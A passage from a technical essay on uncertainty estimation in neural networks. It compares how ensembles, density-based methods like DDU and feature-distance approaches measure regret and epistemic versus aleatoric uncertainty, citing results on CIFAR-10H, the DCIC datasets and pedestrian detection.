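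Fourteen methods are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Results on other datasets varied, with a median correlation of 0.21 across five image datasets with stable regret rankings. On a dataset of people's guesses of the ages of faces, the correlations were 0.64 for near-OOD inputs and 0.47 for far-OOD inputs. A method's OOD score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it identifies regret, though the two are sometimes related.

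The table also shows that a good order doesn't guarantee good predictions. The evidential network ordered its regret best but had the highest average regret of all 14 methods. DDU ordered regret better than the ensemble but had higher average regret. Average regret matters to someone who just wants good predictions, and it depends on the predictions as well as the order.

### Did density measure regret after all?

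DDU's better ordering is surprising if mutual information estimates regret and density doesn't. The ensemble's uncertainty measure explains part of the difference. Ranking by predictive entropy instead of mutual information improved the ensemble's ordering score from 0.478 to 0.450, close to DDU's 0.438.

The choice between the ensemble's epistemic and total uncertainty mattered far more under 0/1 loss. DDU's density scored 0.089, where lower is better, while the ensemble scored 0.347 with its epistemic uncertainty and 0.066 with its total uncertainty. Under this loss, epistemic uncertainty is zero whenever all members favour the same class, as they did for most images in Hofman and colleagues' tests, so it can't rank those images.

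On CIFAR-10H, regret made up about 69% of the networks' expected loss, and ranking images by regret or by expected loss gave almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). A score that is good at identifying high-loss images will therefore also be good at identifying high-regret images on this dataset, even if it can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

The human labels are also an imperfect reference. Fifty labels give only a rough estimate of each probability, and the networks learned from CIFAR-10's original labels, which came from a different labelling process. Some of the measured regret may reflect differences between the two sets of labels.

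Paplhám and colleagues then tested how well each method's two scores work together. They prove that the best way to limit both expected loss and regret is to reject inputs with high values of

(1 − λ) · aleatoric uncertainty + λ · epistemic uncertainty

where λ is between ½ and 1, depending on how tightly the user wants to limit each. At λ = ½, this is the same as ranking by expected loss, and at λ = 1 it is the same as ranking by regret. A method with two good scores could therefore serve every such user by changing the weights.

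The Pareto gap measures how far weighted sums of a method's scores fall short of the best possible trade-offs. It is 0 for a perfect method and 1 for a random order. On CIFAR-10H, combining density with softmax entropy reduced DDU's gap to 0.264, which is 17% smaller than with the better of the two scores alone. The ensemble's gap was 0.262, but combining its two scores reduced its gap by only 3%.

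This is some of the most direct evidence for combining DDU's two scores, which most benchmarks test separately. But Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights using the test images, so a user would probably get somewhat worse results.

The ensemble did better than DDU on all eight image datasets in the DCIC collection, which includes photographs of plankton and trees. Its gap was smaller by 0.01 to 0.06. On two of these datasets, expected loss and regret gave clearly different orders, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty could matter more there. The ensemble's gap was 0.36 on one and 0.23 on the other, against 0.40 and 0.28 for DDU. Both methods remained far from the best possible result.

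### Regret and the choice of data to label

Knowing the true regret often doesn't help a developer choose which data to label. On seven of the DCIC datasets, Paplhám and colleagues computed the true regret for every candidate image and used it to choose which images to label. This worked about as well as random choice on most of the datasets when the training targets were the full distributions of human labels, and usually worse when each image had a single label. On the face-age data, however, it beat random choice by 2.8% with full distributions and 7.5% with single labels.

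Regret measures how much the current model could improve on one input, whereas a new label is useful if it improves the retrained model across all inputs. An unusual image can have high regret, but labelling it helps little if few other images resemble it. This may also have been the problem on Hofman and colleagues' *RandomRBF* dataset.

### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, with true probabilities of 0.99 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat", and every member predicts the reverse. The members agree completely, so the mutual information is zero, but the regret is about 4.5. Mutual information equals the expected regret only if the true distribution is equally likely to be any member's prediction, and here it matches none of them.

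Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they have the same training data, architecture and loss. That is why the ensemble in the DUQ paper missed inputs far from the two crescents of training data. DUQ's distance detected those inputs, but distance wouldn't detect a dog if the network gave it the features of a typical cat.

Paplhám and colleagues cite a related result by Jiménez and colleagues (2026), who retrained models on many datasets drawn from a known synthetic process. This let them measure how much the predictions varied between datasets and how far their average was from the truth (the bias). Methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty through a distribution over predictions, as ensembles do, captured only part of the variation and none of the bias. Adding members to an ensemble would measure their disagreement more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal an error shared by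 all networks trained in the same way.

### Is an ensemble the right standard?

Abe and colleagues also argued that a single larger network can match an ensemble's robustness and uncertainty estimates, and that an ensemble's performance on shifted data largely follows from its accuracy on ordinary data. Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the filters in a single network brought no improvement on strongly distorted images. This doesn't necessarily contradict Abe and colleagues, because they considered single networks about as accurate as an ensemble, and doubling the filters doesn't guarantee that accuracy.

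If Abe and colleagues are right, many comparisons between DDU and ensembles lack an important baseline, a single larger softmax network. These comparisons usually give the ensemble five networks of the same size as DDU's one. The ensemble may therefore win because it uses more computation and predicts more accurately, rather than because disagreement among its members provides unique information. Adding the larger network would help separate these explanations.

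The two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty can be strongly correlated even when both are estimated perfectly. Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the true aleatoric uncertainty and regret on CIFAR-10H, because networks make many of their errors on ambiguous images. This weakens a common criticism of ensembles, made by Mucsányi and colleagues, who took the strong correlation between the two parts as a sign that both measure the same thing. On the DCIC datasets, for networks trained on the full label distributions, the correlation between the true quantities ranged from −0.16 to 0.62. A strong correlation between an ensemble's two scores would be more worrying on the datasets where the true quantities are unrelated.

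### Is feature distance epistemic or aleatoric?

Researchers also disagree about which kind of uncertainty feature distance measures. Most of the methods above treat a large distance as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. But Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, use Mahalanobis distance to measure aleatoric uncertainty in networks that draw boxes around pedestrians in video. They argue that blur, poor light and obstructions move a pedestrian's features away from the overall average, and that more computation can't recover the missing detail.

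For epistemic uncertainty, they use a combination of three other signs:

- The input has few close neighbours among the stored features.
- The neighbouring features vary in only a few directions.
- The features change sharply from one layer of the network to the next.

Their evidence for the aleatoric label is that the distance was larger when the boxes were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.48 over 2,878 detections in one video. This shows that distance is related to errors but not that the errors are unavoidable. An unusual pose could produce a large distance and a bad box, and training on more examples of that pose might fix the error.

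Kumar and colleagues also report that their two scores are almost uncorrelated (0.048 over 21,324 detections). But they chose the weights of the three epistemic signs partly to reduce this correlation, so the low value is weak evidence that the scores measure separate things. They also say the correlations across their datasets and networks range from 0.011 to 0.082, but one of their tables has values up to 0.197.

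The distinction was still useful in practice. A trained controller chose between small and large detectors for each video frame, using a larger one when epistemic uncertainty was high. It used 58% less computation than running the largest detector on every frame, compared with 45% less for a version that used only total uncertainty. However, the controller's training reward included separate terms for the two scores, so part of its behaviour was built in.

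Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026), in *Role-Based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models*, treat Gaussian density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They label the points in laser scans of streets and landscapes. For each point, they compute geometric properties, such as the flatness and tilt of the surrounding surface. Before training any network, they fit one Gaussian per class to these properties. They then give the resulting uncertainty to several networks as an extra input or use it to weight the training examples.

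Density differs from disagreement in that a point's density is the same for every network, so it can't show that one network has learned the point's class better than another. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair found that using density-based uncertainty improved segmentation, but errors matched uncertainty better in only half of their configurations. They used hand-crafted features, so the result may not carry over to densities in learned feature spaces.

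The disagreement over labels arises partly because more data can reduce the Mahalanobis distance without reducing the detector's error. Suppose a developer adds a thousand blurred pedestrians to the data used to fit the Gaussian. The next blurred pedestrian will have a smaller distance, so the distance measures epistemic uncertainty by Mukhoti and colleagues' definition. But if blur has erased the pedestrian's outline, the detector may draw the box no more accurately than before, so Kumar and colleagues can reasonably call the remaining uncertainty aleatoric.
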